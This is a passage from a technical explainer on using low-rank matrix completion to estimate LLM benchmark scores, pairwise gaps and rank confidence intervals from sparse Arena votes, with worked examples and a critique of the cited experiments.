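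Li and colleagues found a smaller gain in real Arena votes than the 39% in the illustration. They repeatedly drew a fifth of the 81,150 votes and estimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score from each draw. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.199 when they fitted each category separately and 0.151 with their most efficient low-rank method, a reduction of 24%. The standard deviation of the estimated probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 at maths fell by about 15%. The illustration assumes equal noise in every cell, whereas real votes carry unequal amounts of information and the largest category had about seven times as many votes as the smallest.

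### Why the overall average barely improves

When the table is complete, a low-rank assumption adds little precision to a model's average over all tasks. In the opening example, where ten tasks measure the same ability, the low-rank estimate of each cell is close to the model's average over the ten tasks. Averaging these estimates gives that same average, so its variance is s²/10 with or without the assumption.

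The general formula replaces the task's leverage with c, the share of the equal-weights pattern that lies in the span of the task factors. If some mixture of the factors gives every task the same weight, c is 1. The variance of a model's overall average is

(s²/n)(u + c − uc),

compared with s²/n for the simple average. When c = 1 the two are equal, whatever the model's leverage. The same holds for the gap between two models' averages, with w in place of u.

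A dominant general factor brings c close to 1 if its weights are fairly even. In the invented two-factor table, the weights on strength were 6, 10, 8 and 11, and c is 0.97, so the low-rank assumption would reduce the standard error of an overall average by less than 2%. For single cells in the same table, the average variance factor is 12/16, so the standard error would fall by about 13%. An evaluator with a complete table therefore has little reason to assume low rank for an overall ranking, but more reason to do so for rankings by task.

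This changes when scores are missing, because simple averages may then cover different tasks. Suppose we know only model A's maths and law scores in the two-factor table (43 and 66) and model B's coding and writing scores (68 and 56). Their averages are 54.5 and 62, which puts B ahead. If the table has rank 2 and we have scores for models C and D on every task, we can recover the missing scores. A's known scores equal 2.4 times C's, minus D's, and B's equal twice D's, minus 0.4 times C's. Applying the same formulas to the missing scores gives the true full averages, 69.5 for A and 53.5 for B, so here the low-rank assumption corrects an unfair comparison as well as reducing noise.

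### Incomplete tables

For a cell with no score, a per-task estimate does not exist, so the evaluator must either use the other cells or run the test. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Noisy Matrix Completion*, calculated how precise the first option can be. If a random share p of the cells is known, the variance of any one estimated cell is approximately

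(s²/p)(u + v).

The product uv is absent because their result is for large tables, where leverages are small.

For a model and a task with average leverage, the variance is s² times the sum of two fractions, the rank divided by the number of scores the model has and the rank divided by the number of scores the task has. The table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has about 31 scores per model and 20 per benchmark, so at rank 2 the variance is (2/31 + 2/20)s², or about 0.16s². In theory, an estimate for a benchmark the model has not been run on would therefore have about a sixth of the variance of a score from running it. This is the best case for an idealised table. The real table is only approximately of rank 2, and its gaps are not random. For a benchmark with eight scores, the variance would roughly double, to (2/31 + 2/8)s², or about 0.31s².

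These formulas assume that nothing is lost by estimating the factors from the noisy scores. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Matrix Completion with Noise*, tested this by comparing a practical method with an ideal one that already has the true tangent space. One simulation used a 1,000-by-1,000 table of rank 2, with a fifth of the cells known and noise of standard deviation 1 in each known cell. The practical method's typical error was 0.24 per cell, much smaller than the noise in a single score. But across their simulations, its error was about 1.68 times that of the ideal method.

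The practical method penalises large singular values, which shrinks the estimated factors and so biases the scores. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues first take the difference between each known score and its fitted value, divide it by p, and add the result to the fitted value. They then keep only the r largest factors of the resulting table. They prove that, in large tables that meet certain conditions, the corrected estimate of a cell is as precise as if the evaluator already knew the levels of every other model and the weights of every other task.

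The low-rank assumption also matters more when scores are missing. Without it, a score in one cell provides no information about any other, so an evaluator would have to fill every cell. The assumption reduces the number of scores needed to an amount proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the rank times the larger dimension of the table, which grows much more slowly than the number of cells. A 1,000-by-1,000 table of rank 3 has a million cells but only 5,991 free numbers. Doubling both dimensions quadruples the number of cells but only roughly doubles the free numbers, to 11,991.

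The logarithm is unavoidable when cells are sampled at random. Candès and Recht point out that every row needs at least one known cell, because otherwise the data contain no information about that model's levels. If an evaluator picks cells at random in a table with 1,000 models, it takes about 7,500 picks on average before every model has a score. That is more than the 5,991 free numbers, and one score per model is still too few to estimate three levels.

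### What the conditions do

These calculations rely on the two conditions of matrix completion, incoherence and random observation, and they also need enough signal in each factor.

Incoherence keeps every leverage close to its average. In a complete table, a high leverage only means that a model or task gains little precision. In an incomplete table, it can make estimation impossible, as in Candès and Recht's example of a table that is zero everywhere except one corner. Candès and Plan show that, under a stronger form of incoherence and with enough random scores, the known cells contain between half and one and a half times their proportional share of the squared size of any change in the tangent space. Every change in the levels or weights therefore alters some of the known scores, which is why the data can determine the levels and weights.

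Each real factor must also have a singular value clearly larger than the largest singular value of the noise, which is roughly s(√m + √n) in a complete table. Otherwise, the fitted factor mostly reflects noise, and the neglected products of errors are no longer small. In the invented two-factor table, the second factor has a singular value of 19.7. If each score had a standard error of 5 points, as in the physics example, the largest singular value of the noise could be about 5 × (2 + 2) = 20. An evaluator who assumed rank 2 would then get a largely random second factor and could not rely on it to show that B beats A at maths.

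Larger tables make weak factors easier to detect. If a factor typically changes each score by a fixed number of points, its singular value grows with √(mn), faster than the noise grows. In a complete 30-by-10 table, a factor matches the noise when it typically changes scores by about half of s. In a complete 84-by-133 table, it matches the noise at a fifth of s, or at about two fifths if only 23.3% of the cells are known.

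Even with strong factors, the variance formula can greatly underestimate the error in some comparisons. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether A's lead over B is larger in maths than in coding. If the two models have nearly the same levels and the two tasks have nearly the same weights, this contrast lies almost entirely outside the tangent space. The formula then gives a variance close to zero, and most of the error comes from the products of errors that it ignores. Xia and Yuan exclude such cases by requiring the contrast to overlap sufficiently with the factors. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure for a single cell whose model and task both have zero leverage, and note that it may not be possible to tell from the data whether a leverage is really that small.

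Observing scores at random justifies dividing by p, because it gives each model and each task roughly its share of the scores. When the gaps are uneven, the average share can be very misleading. In a rank-2 table with an average of 31 scores per model, a model with only five scores contributes about 2/5 to the variance factor instead of 2/31. Its five tasks might also all depend on the same one of the two factors, leaving its level on the other unknown. The sampling doesn't have to be exactly uniform. For votes, *Low Rank for Rank* allows some tasks and pairs of models to be more popular than others, as long as the probabilities stay within fixed multiples of one another, so that every task and every pair still receives votes.

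## How are two models compared on one task from sparse human votes?

Arena's users rarely vote on the comparison an evaluator wants. Li and colleagues took a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, kept the 30 models that appeared most often and sorted the prompts into ten categories. Of the 81,150 votes that remained, 6,583 were on maths prompts. Thirty models form 435 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 15 maths votes, too few to show directly whether users prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4 for maths.

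*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* uses votes from all ten categories to compare two models on one of them. The method fits a low-rank table of hidden scores, then corrects the fitted gap between the two models using votes held out from the fit. On Arena data, it was more precise than estimating each category separately, but a second version, designed to be more robust, did worse than the separate estimates. The theory also covers tables with more than two dimensions, but the experiments use only models and categories.

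### What the votes can reveal

The hidden table has a row for each model and a column for each category. Votes depend only on the differences between scores in a column, so Li and colleagues make each column sum to zero. A score is then how far a model is above or below the average of the 30 models in that category. Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score, fitted to all the maths votes, is 0.687, so it should win σ(0.687) ≈ 67% of votes against a model with an average maths score.

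If an evaluator added ten weak models to the table, Gemini's score would rise even though its answers had not improved. Scores in different categories also have different zero points, because no vote compares a maths answer with a coding answer. A model with a higher score in maths than in coding is further ahead of its rivals in maths, but does not necessarily answer maths prompts better. The gap between two models' scores in one category avoids both problems, because adding a constant to every score in that category does not change the gap.

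The zero-sum rule also keeps the fitting stable. Without a rule like this, infinitely many tables fit the votes equally well. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that the fitted values can then become very large or very small. They use the same rule and mention fixing one model's score as an alternative.

The Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties. Arena's users can declare a tie or reject both answers, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists both as outcomes in this dataset. Ameli and colleagues describe two ways to include ties. One counts a tie as half a win for each model, and the other gives ties their own probability, which rises as the two models' scores get closer.

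### Close matches carry more information

Suppose one model beats another 95% of the time. Most votes will go the expected way whether the gap between them is slightly larger or slightly smaller than we thought, so each vote says little about its size. An even match is more informative. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which for one vote is

I = p(1 − p),

where p is the chance that the first model wins. A small increase in the score gap raises the win chance by p(1 − p) times as much, and a single vote has variance p(1 − p). The information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which is again p(1 − p).

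The information per vote, I, is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0475 when p = 0.95, so one vote on the even match gives as much information about the score gap as about 5.3 votes on the lopsided one. The standard error of a gap estimated from n direct votes is 1/√(nI), so 100 votes give a standard error of 0.20 for the even match and 0.46 for the lopsided one. The win rate, however, is easier to estimate in the lopsided match, where 100 votes give a standard error of 2 percentage points, compared with 5 in the even match.

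In the fit to all the maths votes, Gemini leads Claude by 0.630, which corresponds to a 65.2% chance of winning and information of 0.227 per vote. Fifteen direct votes would estimate this gap with a standard error of about 0.54, nearly as large as the gap itself.

Maths votes involving the other 28 models also help. If Gemini beats a third model more often than Claude does, that is indirect evidence that Gemini is stronger. An indirect comparison through a third model combines two noisy comparisons, so it carries half the information of a direct one. If every pair has the same number of equally informative votes, all the votes together carry 1 + 28/2 = 15 times the information of the direct votes alone, and the standard error falls from 0.54 to 0.54/√15, or about 0.14.

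A per-task estimate already uses these indirect comparisons. With all 6,583 maths votes, it separates the two models clearly, by more than four standard errors. With a fifth of the votes, the standard error would be about 0.31 and the gap only two standard errors, so votes from other categories could help separate them.

### Correcting a low-rank fit

Li and colleagues first split the votes at random into six groups, then set one group aside and fit a low-rank table to the other five. The fit alternates between estimating the models' levels with the tasks' weights fixed and estimating the weights with the levels fixed. After each round, it reduces the table to the chosen rank and caps extreme scores.

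The fitted gap is only a first estimate. Capping can bias it, errors in the estimated factors carry over into it, and it has no simple standard error. The votes set aside provide a correction.

As an invented example, suppose the fitted gap between two models is 0.4 in maths and 0.8 in coding, and the low-rank fit implies that the coding gap is always twice the maths gap. The first model should then win 59.9% of maths votes and 69.0% of coding votes. In the held-out group, it wins 65 of 100 maths votes and 71 of 100 coding votes, which is 5.1 and 2.0 more than predicted.

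Each extra coding win counts double, because the coding gap changes twice as fast as the maths gap. The correction to the maths gap is the weighted number of extra wins divided by the total information:

(1 × 5.1 + 2 × 2.0) / (1² × 24.0 + 2² × 21.4) = 9.1/109.6 = 0.083.

Here 24.0 and 21.4 are the sums of p(1 − p) over the 100 votes in each category. The corrected maths gap is 0.48, with a standard error of 1/√109.6, or 0.10. With only the maths votes, the correction would be 5.1/24.0 = 0.21, giving a gap of 0.61 with a standard error of 0.20.

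Adding the coding votes halved the standard error and moved the maths estimate. Whether the new estimate is better depends on the assumption that the coding gap is twice the maths gap. If that assumption is wrong, the coding votes bias the maths estimate, and the standard error does not include this bias.

In a real table the factors are also uncertain, so many different changes to the table would alter the maths gap by the same amount. The method considers every small change that raises the target (here, the maths gap) by one unit while keeping the rank the same and the columns summing to zero. It then finds the hardest direction, which is the change that would be hardest to detect because the votes carry the least information about it. The method weights each held-out vote in proportion to how much this change would alter the gap between the two models in that vote, so a vote that the change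 would not affect gets no weight.

The corrected estimate is the fitted value plus the average, over the held-out votes, of

(outcome − predicted win chance) × weight,

where the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Li and colleagues repeat the procedure with each group set aside in turn and average the six results. Every vote therefore contributes to both the fitting and the correction, but never to both at once. The spread of the individual votes' contributions gives the standard error.

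The correction works because it cancels most of the error in the first guess. If the fitted table overstates a gap, the first model wins fewer held-out votes than predicted, and the correction is negative. Li and colleagues explain in *Low Rank for Rank* that the weights make the two errors cancel to first order, leaving only products of errors. In the invented example, 65 wins in 100 maths votes correspond to a gap of 0.619. Starting from 0.4, a single correction with the maths votes alone reaches 0.614, so the difference falls from 0.22 to less than 0.01. Separating the two groups of votes also prevents the same chance results from affecting both the weights and the outcomes they multiply.

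### What "efficient" means

The hardest direction also sets a limit on precision. For n votes, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below

(1/n) × max (change in the target)² / (information per vote about the change),

where the maximum is over all the changes that the assumptions allow. The information about a change is the average, over votes, of p(1 − p) times the squared change in the gap that the vote measures.

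This is the efficiency bound. An estimator is efficient, in the statistical rather than the computational sense, if its variance approaches the bound as the number of votes grows. Li and colleagues prove that their corrected estimator is efficient under their conditions.

A low-rank assumption lowers the bound by ruling out some changes that would be hard to detect. In the invented example, if the maths gap could change by itself, only the maths votes would help detect the change, and the information would be 24.0. The assumption ties the two gaps together, so the coding votes also help detect a change in the maths gap, and the information rises to 109.6. A per-task Bradley-Terry fit is also efficient in the same technical sense, but for a table with no low-rank structure.

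The bound applies only to estimators that are unbiased for every table of the assumed rank. An estimator that pulls scores towards zero is biased but can have a smaller variance. The bound also assumes that the rank is correct, so it does not include bias from misspecifying the rank.

### Unequal information and unequal traffic

When all comparisons are equally common and equally informative, the hardest direction is easy to find, and the bound is the leverage formula of the previous section multiplied by a constant. Otherwise, the method has to solve a system of equations with one unknown for each independent change that the assumptions allow. A 30-by-10 table of rank 3 whose columns each sum to zero gives 108 unknowns.

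When the information is unequal, these equations interact, and the solution can give very large weights to a few comparisons. Small errors in the fitted table then produce large errors in the correction. Li and colleagues show that this instability factor lies between a constant and a multiple of √d, where d is the larger dimension of the table. At the upper end, the number of votes needed for valid confidence intervals grows with d² instead of d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor stays constant if the scores are close enough that no match is very lopsided.

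Their remedy, score whitening, divides the difference between each vote's outcome and its predicted chance by the vote's information. In an even match, a win counts as 0.5/0.25 = 2 and a loss as −2. In a match that the favourite wins 95% of the time, an expected win counts as 0.05/0.0475, or about 1, and an upset as −0.95/0.0475 = −20. On average, a given change in the gap a vote measures now changes the whitened score by the same amount for every vote. With uniform traffic, projecting the target onto the tangent space gives the weights directly, without solving a system of equations.

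The disadvantage is that the least informative votes add the most noise to the estimate. A whitened vote has variance 1/I, which is 4 for the even match and 21 for the lopsided one. Suppose half the votes come from each kind of match and all of them measure the same gap. The variance is 6.7/n for the efficient estimator and 12.5/n for the whitened one, so the whitened estimator's standard error is 36% larger. When all matches are close, the two estimators are almost equally precise.

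Whitening alone does not account for uneven traffic. In the Arena data, technical coding has 19,091 votes and general coding has 2,699. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by multiplying each vote by the share its combination of category and models would have under equal traffic, divided by its actual share. A combination with twice its equal share gets a weight of ½, and one with a tenth of its equal share gets a weight of 10. The weighted votes approximate a dataset with equal traffic, but each vote in a rare combination has a large influence, which adds noise.

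The efficient estimator does not need these weights, because its information calculation already uses the actual frequencies. Both estimators need the frequencies, which are hard to estimate directly because many of the Arena table's 4,350 combinations of category and pair are rare. If the choice of models does not depend on the category, an evaluator can estimate the frequencies from about 40 numbers: each category's share of votes and each model's share of appearances. Small errors in these estimates matter little, because the average difference between outcomes and correct predictions is zero whatever the weights. The weights correct only for how often a comparison occurs, not for comparisons that are missing because of how they would have turned out.

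### A simulation with a weak baseline

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated tables with 200 models, 200 tasks and a true rank of exactly 5. The largest score in each table was 5 in absolute value. With 60,000 votes, the relative error (the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square true score) was 0.41 for the low-rank fit and 4.01 for separate fits to each task. The largest error in any cell was 1.8 for the low-rank fit and 12.3 for the separate fits.

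This tenfold difference exaggerates the benefit of sharing votes across tasks. A table of zeros, which treats all the models as equally good, would have a relative error of 1, and the per-task fits were four times worse than that.

The likely reason is that the per-task fits had no regularisation, a penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. Li and colleagues describe none for these fits, whereas the low-rank procedure capped scores at 7, just above the true maximum. Each task had about 300 votes among 200 models, so a typical model appeared in only three. If a model wins all its votes, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as its score rises, so no finite score is best. Even if every match were a coin toss, about 40% of the models in each task would have no wins or no losses.

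A well-chosen penalty would keep the per-task error to at most about 1, because a strong enough penalty sets every score to zero. Sharing across tasks can therefore explain at most a factor of 1/0.41, or about 2.4, in the reported difference.

The same problem is clearer in the simulations in *Low Rank for Rank*. With 50 models, 50 tasks and 4,000 votes, the square root of the total squared error of the per-task fits exceeded 1,000. This is a root-mean-square error of more than 20 per score, when the true scores all lay between −5 and 5.

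Like the main text, the appendix to *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* compares the paper's estimators only with one another and with per-task fits. A penalised per-task fit would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding extreme scores. Another useful baseline would be a single overall score for each model, fitted to the votes from all tasks, which would show whether the extra factors add anything beyond general strength.

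In the simulation, 95% confidence intervals for a single score contained the true value in 94.2% of 500 runs with the efficient estimator and 94.0% with the whitened one. The whitened estimator's median standard error was 28% larger (0.481 compared with 0.377).

Intervals for the chance that one model beats another on one task covered the true value only 89.0% of the time with the efficient estimator and 91.4% with the whitened one. With 80,000 votes, coverage rose to 90.0% and 92.8%. The win chance is a curved function of the gap, so the method's straight-line approximation needs more data to be accurate. The intervals were also wide enough that a comparison could remain undecided. With 60,000 votes, or only 1.5 per cell, the efficient estimator's median standard error was 12 points, so a typical interval extended 24 points each way.

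Another simulation made some tasks and models about ten times as common as others. Coverage stayed between 93.6% and 94.4%, whether the estimators used true or estimated frequencies. The efficient estimator's standard error barely changed, at 0.372, but inverse-probability weighting raised the whitened estimator's standard error to about 0.57.

### The Arena test

The real votes date from 17 April to 25 July 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Li and colleagues first fitted each category separately to all its votes, which gave a 30-by-10 table. Three components accounted for about 95% of the table's sum of squared entries, compared with roughly half for random noise in a table of that shape. Li and colleagues therefore chose rank 3. An evaluator with only a small sample of votes would have to choose the rank from much noisier data.

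They then compared the estimates from random 20% samples of the votes with the per-task fit to all the data. Each sample has about 1,300 maths votes, or nearly 90 per model, so the per-task fits are much more stable than in the simulation and make a fairer baseline. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimates over 500 draws, with the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in brackets.

| Target (full-data value) | Per-task | Efficient | Whitened |
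|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score (0.687) | 0.199 (99.8%) | 0.151 (93.0%) | 0.355 (98.6%) |
| Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4 in maths (0.630) | 0.248 (98.0%) | 0.203 (95.4%) | 0.503 (98.4%) |
| Chance that Gemini beats Claude in maths (0.652) | 0.055 (95.4%) | 0.047 (95.4%) | 0.115 (98.6%) |
| Gemini's lead over o3 in technical coding (0.273) | 0.140 (97.6%) | 0.116 (97.6%) | 0.378 (97.6%) |

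The efficient estimator had the smallest standard deviation for all four targets. Per-task estimates would need 1.4 to 1.7 times as many votes to match it.

The efficient estimator makes an actual comparison only modestly more precise. The median standard error of Gemini's chance of beating Claude was 5.2 points with the efficient estimator and 6.1 points with the per-task one. A typical interval centred on the full-data value of 65% would run from 55% to 75% with the efficient estimator and from 53% to 77% with the per-task one, so both would exclude 50%. For Gemini's lead over o3, the typical interval just includes zero with the efficient estimator (0.273 ± 0.276), so that comparison would usually remain unresolved with either method. *Low Rank for Rank* extends the method from single gaps between models to ranks, certifying whether a model belongs in the top ten.

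The whitened estimator, which Li and colleagues combined with inverse-probability weighting, had a standard deviation 1.8 to 2.7 times that of the per-task estimate, which uses no low-rank structure. They describe this as trading precision for robustness, but the efficient estimator showed little sign of the instability that whitening is meant to prevent.

Fairly even matches may explain why. Gemini ranked first in maths, yet its score implies that it would win only 67% of votes against an average model. The information in such a vote is 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. If most Arena matches are this close, whitening changes little, and most of the extra variance probably comes from the weights given to rare comparisons. Arena results for whitening without those weights would settle the question, but Li and colleagues do not report them.

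The coverage figures suggest that the low-rank estimates may be biased. For Gemini's maths score, the efficient estimator's median standard error was 0.163, slightly larger than the actual standard deviation of 0.151. If the estimates were unbiased and roughly normal, about 97% of the intervals should have contained the full-data value, but only 93.0% did. A bias of roughly 0.09 would explain the difference, and the figures for Gemini's lead over Claude imply a bias of about the same size. The total error in Gemini's score would then be √(0.151² + 0.09²), or about 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the per-task estimate, so about half of the apparent gain would disappear. The bias would be smaller if some of the lost coverage came from standard errors that vary from draw to draw, which is also possible.

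The "true" values in this test are estimates from per-task fits to all the votes. The per-task method is therefore correct by construction, and any difference between the low-rank table and the full-data fit counts as an error. Each 20% sample is also part of the data used to estimate those values. If Li and colleagues drew the samples without replacement, the estimates would vary about 11% less around the full-data fit than around users' real preferences, which would help explain why the coverage of the per-task intervals was often above 95%.

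Gemini's full-data maths score has a standard error of about 0.12, estimated by scaling down the per-task standard error from the 20% samples. A discrepancy of 0.09 could therefore come from noise in the full-data score just as easily as from the low-rank assumption.

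## At what amount of data does sharing across tasks stop helping a ranking?

On Arena's votes, sharing across tasks improved rankings when data were scarce and stopped helping somewhere between 20% and 50% of the 81,150 votes. These results come from *Low Rank for Rank* (May 2026), in which Li and colleagues extend their method from gaps between two models to whole rankings. The point at which sharing stops helping depends on how far the true scores depart from low rank, so no single number of votes applies in every case. The design of the Arena test probably makes the benefit seem to end earlier than it does.

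### Why a rank is harder to infer than a gap

A model's rank on a task is one plus the number of models that score higher. With 30 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank in maths depends on the signs of the 29 gaps between its score and the other models' scores. The errors in these gaps are correlated, because an error in Gemini's own score shifts all 29 in the same direction. If the errors were independent and an evaluator computed a separate 95% confidence interval for each gap, at least one interval would miss the true gap 77% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁹).

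Ranks also move in whole steps. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) notes that the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors", does not generally apply to estimated ranks. One shortcut is to redraw the votes at random many times, rank the models each time, and report the range of ranks that appear. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against this because the intervals tend to be too short when the differences are small. If two models are equally good, one will still come out ahead by chance in the actual votes, and the redraws will put that model ahead more often than the other.

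A safer approach is to compute intervals wide enough to contain all the true gaps at once with 95% probability, then count how many rivals are clearly above or below. The software package *csranks* (2024) ranks countries this way. If every interval contains its gap, the rank interval must contain the true rank, so the coverage for ranks is at least as high as the joint coverage for gaps, as *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) similarly builds rank intervals for benchmark leaderboards from pairwise tests.

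### From votes to a verdict

Li and colleagues begin with a low-rank fit that penalises large singular values. A few cells may still be far off, so they then re-estimate each model's levels from that model's votes, and after that each task's weights from that task's votes, as in the alternating fit of the previous section. When they re-estimate a model's levels, they take its opponents' scores from the initial fit, because otherwise a model that had faced strong opponents would look weak. The initial fit and the two refinements each use a different third of the votes.

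Under their conditions, every error in the refined table is at most ε, a bound that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of votes. The estimated top K can then be wrong only about models whose true scores are within 2ε of the cut-off, which is halfway between the true scores of the models ranked K and K + 1. If those two scores are more than 2ε apart, the estimated top K is correct. A task with a large gap at the cut-off therefore needs far fewer votes to identify the top K than one where several models have similar scores there.

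To get intervals, Li and colleagues apply the one-step correction of the previous section to every gap, which also gives each vote's contribution to each estimate. They then simulate the largest error over all the gaps:

1. Draw a random number from the standard normal distribution for each vote, and multiply the vote's contributions to all 29 gaps by that same number.
2. Add up the results for each gap, divide by the gap's standard error, and record the largest of the 29 values, ignoring signs.
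3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

This percentile replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 in all 29 intervals. It would be about 3.1 for unrelated gaps and is lower for correlated ones. Using one random number per vote for all the gaps preserves their correlations. A claim about one model in all ten categories involves 290 gaps, which raises the multiplier to at most about 3.8.

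The last step is to count the rivals clearly above and clearly below a model. Suppose the intervals place no rival clearly above Gemini and 22 clearly below it. Gemini's rank is then between 1 and 30 − 22 = 8, so the procedure certifies that it is in the top ten but can't determine whether it is in the top five. If at least ten rivals were clearly above a model, the procedure would certify that it is outside the top ten.

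### The simulation and the Arena sweep

In a simulated table of 50 models and 50 tasks with a true rank of 5, sharing across tasks helped at every sample size. With 4,000 votes, the top-five error (the share of the estimated top five that does not belong there) was 0.482 for the low-rank method and 0.730 for separate per-task fits. With 32,000 votes, the errors were 0.167 and 0.360. The low-rank method had a lower error with 8,000 votes (0.339) than per-task fits had with 32,000. With 16,000 votes, it correctly settled whether a randomly chosen model was in the top ten 29% of the time, compared with 8% for per-task fits. Even so, its rank intervals spanned about 37 of the 50 places on average.

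The Arena test used the same 30 models, ten categories and rank 3 as in the previous section. Li and colleagues again produced the reference ranking by fitting each category separately to all the votes. The table shows the top-five error, averaged over the ten categories.

| Share of votes used | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 0.577 | 0.463 | 0.364 | 0.294 | 0.221 |
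| Per-task | 0.654 | 0.528 | 0.427 | 0.333 | 0.198 |

With 10% of the votes, the low-rank method got about 1.8 of the top five wrong and the per-task method about 2.1. This benefit is much smaller than in the simulation, and doubling the per-task method's votes would more than make up for it. With 50% of the votes, the per-task method was slightly better. The top-ten error followed the same pattern. At 20% it was 0.205 for low-rank and 0.233 for per-task, and at 50% it was 0.144 for low-rank and 0.134 for per-task.

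Li and colleagues also computed rank intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro in maths, where it ranks first in the reference.

| Share of votes used | Certified in top ten: low-rank | Per-task | Interval width: low-rank | Per-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 0% | 15.9 | 21.6 |
| 30% | 50% | 16% | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 52% | 32% | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.4 | 6.1 |

The percentages are less precise than 200 independent trials would give, because Li and colleagues resampled those trials from the runs they carried out. Every certification rate in the table is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs. The difference between 22% and 0% is too large to be chance, but the rise from 50% to 52% would be a difference of only one run.

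Sharing across tasks can stop helping in one category while it still helps in others. With all the votes, the low-rank interval for maths was wider than the per-task interval. But when Li and colleagues used all the votes to compute intervals for Gemini in all ten categories at once, the low-rank intervals were narrower on average, at 6.7 places compared with 9.1. The low-rank method also settled whether Gemini was in the top ten in 87% of cases, compared with 61% for the per-task method. For analytical prompts, the low-rank method always certified Gemini as a top-ten model when it had all the votes, while the per-task method never did at any sample size.

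### Where bias outweighs the saving in variance

More votes reduce sampling variance but not misspecification bias. The simulated table had exactly the rank that the low-rank method assumed, so the method had no such bias and continued to perform better.

Suppose the per-task estimate of a score has variance v/n when the evaluator has n votes in total. Sharing reduces the variance to cv/n, where c is a fraction below one, but adds a bias b that stays the same at every n. The expected squared errors are

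per-task: v/n  low-rank: cv/n + b².

The two are equal when (1 − c)v/n = b², so the crossing point is

n* = (1 − c)v/b².

The low-rank estimate is more accurate than the per-task estimate below n* votes and less accurate above it. Halving the bias quadruples n*, because n* depends on the square of the bias.

In the previous section, Gemini's maths score had a standard deviation of 0.199 (per-task) and 0.151 (low-rank) with 20% of the votes. The variances are 0.0396 and 0.0228, so c is 0.58. If we measure n as a share of the dataset, v is 0.0396 × 0.2 = 0.0079 and (1 − c)v is about 0.0034. With a bias of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, the crossing is at 0.0034/0.01, or about a third of the votes. With a bias of 0.05, it is at about 134% of the votes, which is more than the dataset contains. Both biases are small in practical terms, since an error of 0.1 turns an even match into one that the favourite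 wins 52.5% of the time.

The formula treats c as constant, which is wrong when votes are very scarce. In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li and colleagues averaged the standard deviations for their four Arena targets at several sample sizes. The per-task average was 1.24 times the low-rank average with 20% of the votes, 1.47 times with 10%, 1.50 times with 5% and 5.5 times with 2%. The ratio was so large at 2% because the unpenalised per-task fits had become unstable.

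The bias stays constant only because Li and colleagues used rank 3 at every sample size. An evaluator with more votes could use a higher rank, which would reduce the bias and increase the variance. For 30 models and ten categories, rank 3 leaves 108 free parameters, rank 5 leaves 170, and the unrestricted table has 290. At full rank, the low-rank estimate is the same as the per-task estimate. If the rank rose with the amount of data, the benefit of sharing could therefore fade without turning into a loss. Choi, Kwon and Liao (2023), in *Inference for Low-rank Models without Estimating the Rank*, prove that valid inference is possible with any rank at least as high as the true one. They warn that too high a rank adds bias as well as variance unless the procedure corrects for it.

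Bias explains Gemini's wider rank interval in maths less directly. The width of a confidence interval for a gap between two models reflects sampling variance, which the low-rank assumption should reduce at any sample size. But a rank interval also depends on the size of the estimated gaps. If part of Gemini's lead is specific to maths, a rank-3 fit removes some of that lead, so fewer rivals fall clearly below Gemini and its rank interval widens.

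Alternatively, the per-task fit may overestimate Gemini's lead, since the top score in a noisy fit is usually too high. If so, the low-rank fit correctly reduces the lead, and the narrower per-task interval understates the uncertainty. This comparison cannot show which explanation is right. At 100% of the data, every run uses the same votes, so the result covers only one model in one category of one dataset.

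Coverage gives clearer evidence of a systematic difference between the two methods. In the test on all ten categories, the share of low-rank intervals that contained Gemini's reference rank fell from 99.8% with 20% of the votes to 95.8% with all of them. Bias would produce this drop, because the intervals would shrink around a value that does not move towards the reference. The intervals are supposed to be right in all ten categories at once 95% of the time, which 95.8% coverage per category does not guarantee. At that rate there are 0.42 misses per run on average, so all ten could be right in as few as 58% of runs. *Conformalized matrix completion* (2023) warns more generally that intervals derived from an exact low-rank model lose their guarantee when the table is only approximately low rank.

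### A reference that favours the per-task method

The reference is the per-task fit to all the votes, so the per-task method has no measured error at 100% of the data, whatever users really prefer. We can calculate how much this favours the per-task method when the low-rank assumption is exactly right. Suppose a sample contains a share f of the votes, and let D be the noise that sharing would remove from the sample's per-task estimate. The reference is approximately a weighted average of that estimate, with weight f, and the per-task estimate from the remaining votes, so it contains f × D. The sample's per-task estimate contains all of D, so it differs from the reference by (1 − f) × D. The low-rank estimate contains none of D, so it differs by −f × D. The other differences from the reference are the same for both methods, and they are unrelated to D if the low-rank estimate is efficient.

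The two methods therefore tie when f is one half. With more than half of the votes, the per-task method would appear more accurate even if the table were exactly low rank and the low-rank estimate were closer to the truth.

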